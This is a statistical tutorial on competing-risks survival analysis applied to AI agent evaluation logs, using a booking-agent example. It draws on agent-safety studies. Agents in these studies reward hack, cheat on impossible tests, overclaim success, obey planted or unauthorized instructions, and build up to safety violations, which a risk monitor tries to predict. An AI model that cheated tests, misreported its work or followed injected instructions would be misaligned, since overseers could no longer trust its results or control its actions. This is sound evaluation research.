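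The excess also varies widely in real data. Across six medical data sets, Espuny-Pujol found an excess of between 0.4 and 14.6 points for the event of interest. In two of them, competing events made up about 40% of all events, yet the excess was 7.7 points in one and 0.4 in the other. A likely reason is that 89% of patients in the second data set were censored, so few events of either kind occurred. The order of events cannot explain the difference, since the paper's index of ordering is 0.60 for both.

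Satagopan and colleagues also found that Kaplan–Meier overstated risk much more in one disease than in another. Among 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder, they estimated the risk of blood cancer by age 40 at 47.8% with Kaplan–Meier and 31.8% after accounting for competing risks. Among 305 women with breast cancer, they estimated the 15-year risk of dying from it at 18.6% and 17.6%, respectively. The difference in how many people died of competing causes is enough to explain the contrast, since 26% of the people with Fanconi anaemia died without blood cancer, while 8% of the women died of something other than breast cancer. Satagopan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how closely the competing deaths were related to the disease, but how much Kaplan–Meier overstates the risk depends only on the hazards and their timing.

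The error persists when an analyst compares two groups. In the Danish study of patients with blood clots, Sørensen and colleagues also followed a matched sample of the general population. The patients' ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 7.5 percentage points higher than the matched sample's with the naive method, but only 3.3 points higher with Aalen–Johansen. The naive method inflated the patients' risk more because competing deaths were more common among them (48%, against 30%).

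### Continuous time

When the log records clock time rather than steps, the hazard becomes a rate. Del Sole, Lijoi and Prünster (2026), in *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks*, give the standard definitions. The cause-specific hazard is the probability of ending by cause k in a very short interval after time t, given survival to t, divided by the length of the interval:

hₖ(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ and C = k | T ≥ t)/Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

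Survival and cumulative incidence are then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du) and Fₖ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ hₖ(u)S(u) du.

The integral replaces the sum over steps, and the exponential replaces the product. Suppose tool errors end runs at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, and all causes together end them at a constant 0.5 per hour. The probability that a run has ended in a tool error after two hours is (0.1/0.5) × (1 − e⁻¹), or 12.6%.

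The Aalen–Johansen sum given earlier estimates Fₖ from data, with one term for each distinct time at which a run ended. The survival weights must still come from the product formula, because combining step-by-step hazards with the exponential survival curve would make the three incidences in the 200-run example sum to 82% instead of 77.5%.

When hazards depend on covariates, such as the model's version, fitting them in discrete time differs from fitting them in continuous time. In continuous time, the likelihood (the probability of the data as a function of the unknown hazards) splits into one factor per cause, and software can fit each factor separately. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization*, a 2023 paper on grouped event times, points out that the likelihood does not split this way when time comes in steps. At each step a run either continues or ends in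 exactly one way, so a higher probability for one ending limits the probabilities of the others. Without covariates, dₖ(t)/n(t) is still the best-fitting value.

### When the hazards are constant

If every hazard stays the same from step to step, the estimator reduces to a single formula. The probability of getting through t − 1 steps is (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹, so the cumulative incidence by step K is

Fₖ(K) = hₖ[1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)ᴷ⁻¹].

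The bracket is a geometric series whose sum is [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]/h, which gives

Fₖ(K) = (hₖ/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

The first factor is the share of endings due to cause k, and the second is the probability that a run has ended by step K. With no limit on steps, the second factor becomes 1, which leaves the ratio e/(s + g + e) that applied to safe stops.

That ratio alone is of little use for predicting the outcome of a run with a limited number of steps. Bouke compares two agents for which authorized completion and an out-of-scope effect are equally likely at each step, with no safe stops. Without a step limit, half of each agent's runs would eventually end in an out-of-scope effect. For the agent whose hazards are both 1% per step, the probability of an out-of-scope effect within ten steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 9.1% (Bouke prints 0.092). For the agent whose hazards are both 10%, it is 44.6%.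 This difference would be missing from an evaluation that reported only the ratio of harm to success.

Solving the formula for K gives the largest budget that keeps the risk of an out-of-scope effect at or below a tolerance ε:

K = ln(1 − εh/e)/ln(1 − h), rounded down.

For a tolerance of 5%, the largest budget is five steps for the agent with 1% hazards and zero for the agent with 10% hazards. If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too large. Bouke cautions that the result holds only if the hazards do not change with the budget. An agent that knows it has few steps left might take more risks.

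The formula can fail even when the hazard of interest is constant, as it does for the 200 runs. Those runs were at risk for 200 + 150 + 60 = 410 steps in total, with 41 tool errors and 140 endings of any kind. The pooled hazards are 10% for tool error and 34.1% for all endings, so the formula gives a three-step incidence of 20.9% for tool error instead of 22%. The hazard of tool error was exactly 10% at every step, but the hazard of success rose from 10% to 30%. Because the formula uses an average success hazard for every step, it removes too many runs through success at the start and leaves too few to fail later.

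### Confidence intervals by resampling tasks

Evaluators often run each task several times. Runs of the same task tend to end alike, since a confusing itinerary is confusing every time, and five runs of one task therefore carry less information than one run of each of five tasks. Suppose the 200 runs consist of five runs on each of 40 tasks. A cluster bootstrap then gives a confidence interval in four steps:

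1. Draw 40 tasks at random from the original 40, with replacement, so that some tasks appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all five runs of each task drawn, including those that the outage interrupted.
3. Recalculate n(t), the hazards, S(t) and the cumulative incidences from the new set of runs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

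*Nonparametric Analysis of Nonhomogeneous Multi-State Processes based on Clustered Observations* (Bakoyannis, 2019) proves that this method is valid for the Aalen–Johansen estimator in large samples, no matter how the runs within a cluster depend on one another. The proof covers medical studies in which the clusters are hospitals, and it carries over to tasks if the tasks are a random sample. Clustering makes the usual standard error too small but does not bias the estimate of 22%.

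Correlation between runs of the same task can widen the intervals considerably. If the 200 runs were independent, the 95% interval for tool error would be roughly 16% to 28%. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, an interval widens by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.7, and the interval becomes roughly 12% to 32%. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each of fifteen tasks five times and reports that intervals accounting for the grouping were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that ignored it. With so few tasks, even the bootstrap intervals are only approximate.

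If some tasks have more runs than others, the analyst must also decide whether to average over runs or over tasks. Suppose one task has 50 runs that all end in a tool error, and nine tasks have five runs each with no tool errors. The incidence of tool errors is 53% averaged over runs and 10% averaged over tasks. Bakoyannis gives a version of the estimator for each average. The task version divides each run's weight by the number of runs of that task, and is usually better when evaluators have rerun the tasks that caused problems.

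### Markov chains and SafetyDrift

The Aalen–Johansen estimator places every unfinished run in one state, "still going", but a log usually contains more detail. For example, an agent that has just opened a file of passwords is probably closer to causing harm than one that has read a public web page. A Markov chain can use this information. It is a multi-state model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. An absorbing state is one that a run never leaves.

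In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) used such a chain to predict safety violations that build up from steps that each look harmless, such as reading customer records and then sending an email. They wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, code debugging, and research and communication. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted each task five to ten times in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs and 2,947 steps.

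Dhodapkar and Pishori described the agent's situation after each step by the most sensitive data it had accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. Twelve rules sorted the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels. "Violated", the only absorbing state, meant that the agent had accessed sensitive data or credentials, used the network and done something irreversible. From 285 of the runs, they estimated the probability of moving from each level to the next:

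| Present level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

The risk over several steps is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that lead to a violation. An agent at the mild level can violate at once (13%), stay at mild and then violate (74% × 13%), or move to elevated and then violate (13% × 7%), so its risk within two steps is 23.5%. Repeatedly multiplying the full matrix by itself gives the risk for any number of steps. Over five steps, the risk from the mild level is 46.3%.

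The critical level has a lower five-step risk, 29.5%, which Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute to the mixture of tasks. The mild level occurred disproportionately in research and communication, where all 100 runs ended in a violation, while critical states were spread across all four categories. When they fitted a separate chain to each category, the five-step risk from the mild level was 85.1% in research and communication, while the risk from every level was below 5% in system administration and code debugging.

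They then built a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted risk for the category crosses a threshold. On 72 held-out runs, it caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with false alarms on 38.2%. However, they split the data by run rather than by task, so some test runs may have come from tasks also used for fitting.

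Some violations may also be labelling errors. The rules detect when an agent sends an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the sensitive parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks, which often require the agent to send a message.

The chain's main weakness for competing risks is that it has no state for success. Every row of the table sums to 100% without one, so a run that finishes its task drops out of the counts. The model then implies that every agent will eventually commit a violation, which Dhodapkar and Pishori say applies only to agents that operate indefinitely without supervision. This is another form of the Kaplan–Meier error. If a run at the critical level also had a 7% chance of finishing its task at each step, its eventual risk of a violation would be 50% instead of 100%.

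*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that uses a Markov chain with success and failure as absorbing states. If the chain has only one state for unfinished runs, its formula is the same as the constant-hazard formula. The method also tests the Markov assumption in two ways. The first test compares predicted and observed times to success, and the second checks whether knowing the state before the present one improves the prediction. On 15 simulated data sets in which that earlier state did matter, only the second test detected the problem, and it did so in all 15, so a chain can match the observed times to success even when the Markov assumption is false.

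SafetyDrift's data failed a test of the second kind. Using the previous level as well as the present one raised accuracy in predicting the next level from 75.3% to 81.6%, but a monitor that used both levels performed no better. TraceToChain has so far been tested only on simulated runs, where its predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 5.3 points.

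## Comparing safeguards and predicting the effect of removing a failure mode

The 200 runs all come from one version of the booking agent. To learn what a safeguard changes, an analyst needs runs with and without it, and a model that relates each hazard to whether the safeguard was present. It is harder to predict what will happen once a safeguard has eliminated one kind of failure, because nobody has observed such runs.

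### Regression on cause-specific hazards

Cox regression, the standard method in medicine, gives each cause k its own equation:

hₖ(t | x) = hₖ₀(t) × exp(βₖx).

Here x is 1 for a run with the safeguard and 0 for a run without it, and hₖ₀(t) is the hazard without it. The hazard ratio is exp(βₖ). A ratio of 0.5 for tool error means the safeguard halves the hazard of tool error at every moment.

The analyst can estimate this ratio without knowing hₖ₀(t). Suppose three runs without the safeguard and two with it are still going when one of the five ends in a tool error. If the ratio is 0.5, the runs have weights of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the probability that the failure strikes a run with the safeguard is 1/4. For each tool error, software calculates the probability that it would strike the group it did, with or without the safeguard, and then finds the ratio that maximizes the product of these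 probabilities. Runs that end in any other way leave the risk set as if censored.

Separate equations for each failure mode matter when a safeguard reduces one failure but increases another. Kim compared mild with intense preparation for a transplant in patients aged 50 or over. Mild preparation had a hazard ratio of 0.63 for death from the treatment (p = 0.1) and 1.62 for relapse (p = 0.044). With the two events combined, the ratio was 1.16 (p = 0.4), which showed no clear difference between the preparations. A safeguard that prevents tool errors but increases misgeneralization could similarly leave the overall failure rate unchanged.

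When time comes in steps, a multinomial regression handles all the endings at once. The analyst turns each run into one row per step, so the 200 runs become 200 + 150 + 60 = 410 rows, and marks each row as continuation, tool error, misgeneralization or success. The regression models the odds of each ending against continuation:

ln[hₖ(t)/h₀(t)] = αₖ(t) + βₖx,

where h₀(t) is the probability that the run continues and αₖ(t) sets the level for each step. At step 1, the odds of tool error are 10%/75%, or 0.133. If a safeguard halves them and every other coefficient is zero, the hazard of tool error falls to 5.3%, but the hazard of misgeneralization rises from 5% to 5.3%, since the other three outcomes share what tool error gives up. A coefficient of zero therefore means unchanged odds against continuation, which is not quite the same as an unchanged hazard.

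Covariates can also change from row to row. For example, an analyst can enter the number of tool faults so far and estimate whether the hazard of misgeneralization rises with it. This uses only recorded events. However, a rise might mean that some tasks are prone to both problems, rather than that faults cause misgeneralization. Bouke notes that two studies have fitted step-level regressions to tens of thousands of agent runs, each modelling only one kind of ending.

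### Fine and Gray's subdistribution hazard

A hazard ratio doesn't directly give the number of additional runs that will end in misgeneralization, because incidence depends on all the other hazards too. In 1999 Fine and Gray proposed a regression for the cumulative incidence itself. It uses the subdistribution hazard:

hₖ*(t) = P(T = t and C = k | T ≥ t, or T < t and C ≠ k).

The risk set contains the runs that are still going and those that have already ended in some other way. A run that succeeded at step 1 is still in the risk set for misgeneralization at step 3, even though it can no longer misgeneralize. The table compares the two risk sets for misgeneralization in the 200 runs, with the observed runs at step 3 weighted up to replace the 30 that the outage interrupted.

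| Step | Misgeneralizations | Runs still going | Cause-specific hazard | Fine and Gray's risk set | Subdistribution hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 5% | 200 | 5% |
| 2 | 15 | 150 | 10% | 190 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 9 | 90 | 10% | 175 | 5.1% |

The odd risk set is there so that the ordinary product formula gives the right incidence: 1 − (0.95 × 0.921 × 0.949) = 17%. In a Fine–Gray regression, a ratio above 1 always means a higher incidence, and a ratio below 1 a lower one.

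Suppose a safeguard makes the agent check before it repeats a call, which halves the hazard of tool error to 5% at each step and leaves the other hazards unchanged. The incidence of tool error falls from 22% to 11.6%. Misgeneralization rises from 17% to 18.2%, because more runs last long enough to reach it. The cause-specific hazard ratio for misgeneralization is exactly 1, but its subdistribution hazard is 1.00, 1.07 and 1.16 times the old value at the three steps. A Fine–Gray regression would therefore show that the safeguard increases misgeneralization.

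For this reason Paul Allison, in a post for the statistics seminar company Statistical Horizons, argued that Fine–Gray regression is not valid for causal questions. He simulated 10,000 cases with two competing events, A and B, in which variable X affected only A and variable Z affected only B. Cause-specific regression estimated the effect of Z on A at −0.009 on the log scale, close to the true value of zero. Fine–Gray regression estimated it at −0.214, which would wrongly suggest that Z protects against A. The estimate was negative because Z caused more B events, leaving fewer cases in which A could happen. A reader added an example in which treatment triples the rates of both events. The Fine–Gray ratio was about 1.2 for each event instead of 3, because tripling both rates leaves their final shares unchanged.

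Cause-specific estimates can also be wrong when a hidden factor raises or lowers both risks together. When Allison added such a factor to the simulation, the cause-specific estimate for Z on A was −0.067, which is closer to zero than the Fine–Gray estimate of −0.185 but still wrong. The only effective remedy he offers is to measure the shared risk factors and include them as covariates.

In their defence, Fine and Gray never claimed to estimate causal effects. They wanted to describe how covariates relate to incidence, and Allison accepts that this is useful for prediction. A travel company that sets money aside for missed meetings needs to know how many there will be, whatever the reason. *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data* (Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos, 2020) likewise makes the choice of model depend on the question, with the cause-specific hazard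 for identifying risk factors. But prediction doesn't require the Fine–Gray model, because an analyst can put the fitted cause-specific hazards into the incidence formula. Doing so also shows why an incidence changed. In another of Kim's examples, patients who received cord blood had less chronic graft-versus-host disease than other transplant patients, partly because more of them relapsed or died before it could develop.

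### Removing tool errors from the 200 runs

An analyst can use the same formula to predict the effect of a repair that eliminates tool errors. The analyst sets the hazard of tool error to zero, keeps the other hazards the same, and recalculates survival. The total hazard at step 1 falls from 25% to 15%, so 85% of runs reach step 2. The total hazard at step 2 is 30%, so 59.5% of all runs reach step 3. The incidence of misgeneralization becomes 5% + 10% × 85% + 10% × 59.5% = 19.45%.

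| State at the end of the budget | With tool errors | Without tool errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 22% | – |
| Misgeneralization | 17% | 19.45% |
| Success | 38.5% | 44.85% |
| Still going | 22.5% | 35.7% |

Misgeneralization rises by 2.45 percentage points, although the model is no worse at any step. More than half of the 22 percentage points of runs that used to end in tool errors are instead still unfinished when the budget runs out, so the repair would look better with a larger budget.

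Even "other hazards unchanged" is ambiguous when time is divided into steps. Deleting tool error from a multinomial regression keeps the odds of each remaining outcome relative to continuation fixed, rather than the hazards. The hazard of misgeneralization at step 1 then becomes 5/90, or 5.6%, and its incidence over three steps is 21.0%. Holding the hazards fixed assumes that a run that would have had a tool error always survives that step, whereas holding the odds fixed allows it to end there in another way. The difference between the two results shrinks as the steps get shorter.

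### What would have happened to the other runs

A more serious doubt is whether the remaining hazards would stay the same after a repair. Engineers often think of each run as having a latent failure time for each cause, which is when that cause would have ended the run if no other cause had done so first. The log records only the earliest of these times. If a run ended in a tool error at step 1, its misgeneralization time is missing, and predicting the effect of preventing tool errors means filling in that time.

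Twenty of the 200 runs ended in a tool error at step 1. Without that error, about 10% of them would misgeneralize at step 2 if the booking service fails at random, but perhaps all of them would if it fails mainly on strange itineraries. The log would be identical in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which estimate is right.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. The records determine only the cause-specific hazards, which are the rates at which each cause acts among units on which no cause has yet acted. Whatever dependence produced those hazards, one can construct a latent time for each cause that has the same hazard and is independent of the others. The earliest constructed time and its cause then have the same joint distribution as in the real data. Every dependent model therefore has a matching independent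 model that fits equally well, so a good fit is no evidence of independence.

His example shows how far apart the twins can be. Two causes of death have latent times T₁ and T₂ with

P(T₁ > t₁ and T₂ > t₂) = exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.1t₁t₂).

If the first cause were the only one, 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, would die of it by time 4. An analyst who assumes independence would integrate the observed hazard, 0.1 + 0.1t, and get 1 − exp(−1.2), or 70%. More data would narrow the uncertainty around 70% without moving the estimate toward 33%.

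Some statisticians have concluded that analysts should avoid latent times and use only cause-specific hazards. Lindqvist replies that engineers often know something about the mechanism and should use it. For example, a maintenance crew replaces parts that look close to failure, so the replacement time depends on when the part would have failed. Suppose the part gives a warning first and the crew's chance of noticing it does not depend on the part's age. The failures the crew misses are then a representative sample of all the failures that would have occurred, and their ages give the distribution of failure times without maintenance. A monitor that stops agents when they seem about to misbehave is similar. If it catches late trouble as reliably as early trouble, the timing of the failures it misses shows when the others would have happened. This assumption does not hold if the monitor improves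 as the log grows longer.

Covariates can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which they overturn the negative result, if they act on the latent times through a proportional-hazards or accelerated-time model. Identification then depends on the form of the model, which the analyst must defend.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without any assumption about dependence, the data still limit the answer. Let Gₖ(t) be the probability that cause k would act by time t if nothing else could end the run. In 1976 Peterson showed that

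Fₖ(t) ≤ Gₖ(t) ≤ F(t),

where F(t) is the probability that a run has ended in any way. The lower limit applies if none of the runs that ended otherwise would have met cause k by time t, and the upper limit if all of them would have. For misgeneralization by step 3, the limits are 17% and 77.5%. The 23.1% that one minus Kaplan–Meier gave for these runs is the value under independence.

If the booking tool is repaired, runs can still end in success, so the limits are narrower. At least the original 17% of runs would still misgeneralize. At most, the 22% that had tool errors would also misgeneralize, for a total of 39%. This upper limit assumes that a run that avoids a tool error at step 3 can misgeneralize within the same step; otherwise, the limit would be 34.5%. Both limits assume that a more reliable tool doesn't change how the agent behaves in the other runs. If it does, the share of runs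 that misgeneralize could fall outside them.

Assuming independence can give the most optimistic estimate of the failure rate that would remain after a cause is removed. Lindqvist gives an example, adapted from Bedford and Meilijson, in which two causes have constant hazards λ₁ and λ₂ and the latent time of the first cause also has a constant rate. That rate can be anything from λ₁ up to, but not including, λ₁ + λ₂, and independence gives λ₁. With hazards of 0.1 and 0.4 per hour, the true rate of the first cause alone could be almost five times what the standard calculation gives.

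Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between reporting only the bounds and relying on a single assumption. Statisticians often use a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one and specifies how strongly they depend on each other. If the copula is known, the data determine each latent distribution. Kaishev, Dimitrova and Haberman, in *Modelling the joint distribution of competing risks survival times using copula functions*, use a system of differential equations that links the observed survival functions to those for each cause alone. Analysts can't determine the copula from the data, so they try several strengths of dependence and report how much the answer changes.

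A simpler version can be calculated by hand for the 200 runs. Let m be the hazard of misgeneralization in runs that escape a tool error, divided by the hazard in the other runs at the same step. This version assumes that the hazard of success is unchanged.

| m | Misgeneralization by step 3 after the repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 19.45% |
| 2 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 23.75% |
| 5 | 27.25% |

At m = 5, half of the rescued runs that are still going misgeneralize at each later step. Hidden difficulty (called frailty when it multiplies the hazard) probably raises both hazards, so values of m above 1 seem more plausible than values below 1. An evaluator could narrow the range by reading the requests in the runs with tool errors and counting the unusual ones.

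Published evaluations contain gaps of this kind. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task intends. The model Kimi K2.5 ran no experiments in 99 of 178 judged runs, and it reward hacked in 46.8% of the rest. That rate would hold for a version that always ran experiments only if the idle runs were like the others. Assuming no idle run was counted as a hack, the rate for such a version could be anywhere from about 21% to 76%, depending on how many of the idle runs would have become hacks.

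### Evidence that failure modes interact

Researchers can vary the causes of failure in experiments instead of assuming how they relate. Lia and Dipta ran each of 618 tasks with no added problem, with one kind of problem at a time, and with all the kinds that applied to the task at once. The four kinds were an instruction from a person without authority over the task, instructions planted in a record, a request that required changes in an app outside the task, and an unclear server error.

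Separately, the four troubles lowered the average pass rate by 31.8, 6.7, 15.9 and 12.9 percentage points, a total of 67.3, but together they lowered it by only 38.2. If each had removed passes independently of the others, 21.4% of runs would have passed with all four present. In fact 31.3% passed, and each of the 16 models did better than independence predicted for it. The troubles evidently often make the same tasks fail, so removing one while the others remain would probably raise the pass rate by less than that trouble lowers it on its own.

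Some models passed more tasks when more kinds of trouble were present. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks when the unauthorized instruction was the only trouble and 56.0% when all four kinds were present. In runs where it read the instruction, it obeyed 56% of the time when that was the only trouble and 37% of the time with all four. Perhaps seeing several odd requests together makes a model more cautious about each. Removing the other three kinds of trouble made this model more likely to obey the instruction, which is direct evidence against treating the remaining risks as fixed.

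The same experiment recorded overclaiming, in which an agent reports success on an unfinished task or claims an action it never took. It occurred in 27.4% of runs without trouble, 59.3% with the unauthorized instruction alone, and 61.4% with all four kinds of trouble. Much of the rise occurred because more runs failed, since an agent can hardly overclaim on a task it has completed. The number of failed runs more than doubled, while the share of them that ended in a false report of success rose only from 81% to 88%. A safeguard that prevented the failures would therefore also prevent most of the overclaiming, even if the agent became no more honest about the failures that remained.

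Lia and Dipta also found that 18.9% of the failures in the combined runs did not appear in any of the matching runs with a single kind of trouble. They treat this as an upper limit on the share due to interaction. Each combined run has only one matching run for each kind of trouble, so a failure that one kind causes on some attempts may be missing from that run by chance. They did not test removing a single kind of trouble from the full set, which is the comparison that an operator planning one repair would need.

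In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for a mechanism by which one failure might lead to another. They had models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no mention of cheating, and took the difference between the models' average internal activations in the two cases. This difference gives a direction, and they call a model's activation along it task badness. Task badness rose as a model read that its fix had failed more and more times. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. When the model cheated, task badness had risen over the previous ten turns from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the model's activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points.

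Steering experiments tested whether this state causes cheating by changing it directly. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, and adding the same amount on another raised it from 41% to 87%. Larger subtractions stopped the cheating because the model began to report that failed tests had passed. If tool errors contribute to the same state, repairing the tool would lower the hazard of cheating, and a calculation that held this hazard fixed would predict too much cheating after the repair. However, the steering results come from one model and two tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the measure was high in failing runs whether or not they ended in cheating.

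### Stopping early or cheating less

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the fall in GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% when the model could flag a task for a human. The benchmark alters the tests in two collections of coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions, which means a model can pass only by cheating. These figures come from the version built from realistic software repairs. Its instructions already told models to stop and explain if a test was flawed, but the software returned them to the task after every failed submission. Letting a model end the run at once by submitting a flag also cut the rate for OpenAI's o3, from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

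Two very different changes could explain why GPT-5's cheating rate is 54% without the flag and 9% with it. Suppose that each run lasts up to 50 turns, that the hazards are constant and that only cheating or a flag can end a run early. The 54% rate then corresponds to a cheating hazard of 1.5% per turn. If that hazard stays the same when the flag is added, the model must raise the flag with a probability of about 15.6% per turn to bring the incidence down to 9%, and roughly 91% of runs end with a flag. If the model never uses the flag, its cheating hazard must fall to about 0.19% per turn, and the whole reduction comes from the effect of the new option's wording on the model's behaviour.

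A count of the flags would separate these extremes, and the turn at which each flag occurred would help separate the cases in between. According to Bouke, the benchmark never recorded the flag as a separate outcome, so the published rates do not include this information. The distinction matters to a developer who moves the model to software without a flag, because the model would return to cheating in about 54% of tasks if the cheating hazard never changed.

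*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 66 of the 348 altered tasks in this version because the changed test file was broken and, for example, would not compile. Faulty tasks make the exact rates uncertain but are unlikely to explain a drop from 54% to 9% on the same set of tasks. The problem is also not confined to the models of 2025, since *CheatBench* (2026) found that current frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat.

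### Removing a cause at random

The most reliable way to learn a repair's effect is to apply it in randomly chosen runs and not in the others. An evaluator could run every booking task with both the ordinary tool and a repaired one, then compare the incidence of misgeneralization. If the incidence rose from 17% to about 19.5%, the assumption of unchanged hazards would be accurate enough for this agent and these tasks. A rise to 30% would suggest that the tool had mostly been failing on runs that already had a high risk of misgeneralization. Step records from both arms would show whether the hazard itself had changed.

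The repair must be one that somebody could carry out. "Removing tool errors" is too vague to define an experiment, because replacing the booking service, giving clearer error messages and teaching the agent to check before it retries would all reduce tool errors but would put different text in front of the agent and might affect misgeneralization differently. In ImpossibleBench, an evaluator could honour a random half of the model's flags and ask it to continue after the rest. The continued runs would show how many flagged runs would otherwise have ended in cheating, though a model whose flag has just been ignored may behave differently from one that never had the option.

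When several causes may interact, a factorial experiment tests every combination. Bouke cites a study of 1,800 agent runs that varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints and whether an unsafe opportunity was present. Agents caused out-of-scope effects only when constraints were weakened and an opportunity was present. Restoring the constraints or removing the opportunity would each eliminate all the harm, so adding the benefits of the two repairs would count the same harm twice.

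Randomization gives the total effect of a safeguard on misgeneralization, including any effect that comes from keeping more runs going, so that more of them can misgeneralize. To divide this total, Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, imagine splitting a treatment into two components, one that acts on the event of interest and one that acts on the competing event. The separable direct effect is the part of the treatment's effect that does not pass through the competing event, and the separable indirect effect is the part that passes only through it. Neither definition requires a world in which the competing event (death, in medicine) cannot happen.

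Suppose a safeguard for the booking agent consists of a retry check, which halves the hazard of tool error, and a warning about unusual trips, which halves the hazard of misgeneralization. Applied to the 200 runs, they give these incidences:

| Components in use | Misgeneralization by step 3 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17.0% |
| Retry check only | 18.2% |
| Warning only | 8.9% |
| Both | 9.5% |

The whole safeguard lowers misgeneralization by 7.5 points. If the warning is added first, it lowers misgeneralization by 8.1 points (the direct effect), and the retry check then raises it by 0.6 points (the indirect effect). *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) points out that these two effects add up to the total effect. If the retry check is added first, it raises misgeneralization by 1.2 points and the warning then lowers it by 8.7, so an analyst has to state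 which component comes first.

Doctors usually cannot give the components of a drug separately, so they must assume that the components act through distinct pathways. A developer can often switch each of a safeguard's two parts on and off and run all four combinations, but the interpretation still depends on each part affecting only the failure mode it targets. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) covers the case where components also affect shared causes of both events, so the effects no longer divide neatly into direct and indirect ones. A retry check could affect a shared cause by filling the agent's context with booking records, which might distract it from news of a strike. The hazard of misgeneralization would then differ between the arm with only the retry check and the arm with neither component, and the developer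 could see this difference in the step records.

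## Choosing a time scale, and hidden differences between tasks

Step records identify when each failure happened by its step number, but an analyst could also use the minutes elapsed or the amount of text the agent had produced. A hazard that is constant on one time scale can rise or fall on another. Suppose that outages of the booking service end 1% of the remaining runs each minute. If the agent's first three steps take one, two and four minutes because it has more to read each time, the hazard of an outage at those steps is 1%, 2% and 3.9%, although the service's reliability has not changed. The best time scale is usually the one on which opportunities for the failure occur at a steady rate.

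| Clock | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Tool errors, since each call can produce one | Steps differ in size from one agent to another |
| Tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) | Mistakes that grow likelier as the agent's context fills up | A wordy model ages faster without doing more |
| Wall time | Outages, expired sessions, fares that sell out | It depends on how fast the servers are |
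| Human time for the task | Comparisons between short and long tasks | Nobody can observe it during a run |
| Calendar time | Misuse, as new tricks spread among users, and updates to models or tools | Runs at very different stages share a date |

Misgeneralization has no natural time scale. It depends on when the agent meets something unlike its training, which could happen at a particular step (an odd itinerary) or on a particular date (the strike).

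Bouke uses attempts as the clock and requires the analyst to fix the unit in advance and apply it identically in every condition, because the choice of unit can change which agent looks safer. For example, suppose one booking agent makes ten small calls per trip with a 2% hazard of tool error at each, and another makes five larger calls at 3%. If nothing else ends a run, 18% of the first agent's trips end in a tool error and 14% of the second's, so the second agent is safer per trip despite its higher hazard per call. After choosing one clock, an analyst can still include others, such as the date or the tokens used so far, as covariates in a step-level regression.

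### Two survival studies with a single event

Bogdanov and colleagues measured time in steps in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a reward of 1 and end the run, or wait; waiting to the end earned 2. They collected 84,540 runs from eight models under 64 conditions, which varied the persona the agent played, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting. The event is the first claim, and runs without one are censored at step 20. Almost nothing else ended a run, so one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate is safe to use here and gives the share of runs in which the agent has claimed, which reached about one in six by the end.

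Pooled over all models, the hazard was highest at the start, when 6.2% of the runs claimed, and low afterwards. GPT-4o-mini had a nearly flat hazard, GPT-OSS-20B had an early spike, and Llama-3.1-8B had a second peak late in the run, so the pooled curve describes none of the three well.

Bogdanov and colleagues also classified the reasons agents gave for claiming. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of claims in the first six steps but only 16.0% in the last six, by which time fatigue had risen to 19.7%. The share citing impulse would have fallen even if no agent's motives had changed, because many runs in which the agent played a child ended long before the last six steps. Agents playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of claiming at any given step that agents playing an adult had, and 53.8% of the children's claims cited impulse. The published percentages do not show how much of the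 shift was due to these runs ending early.

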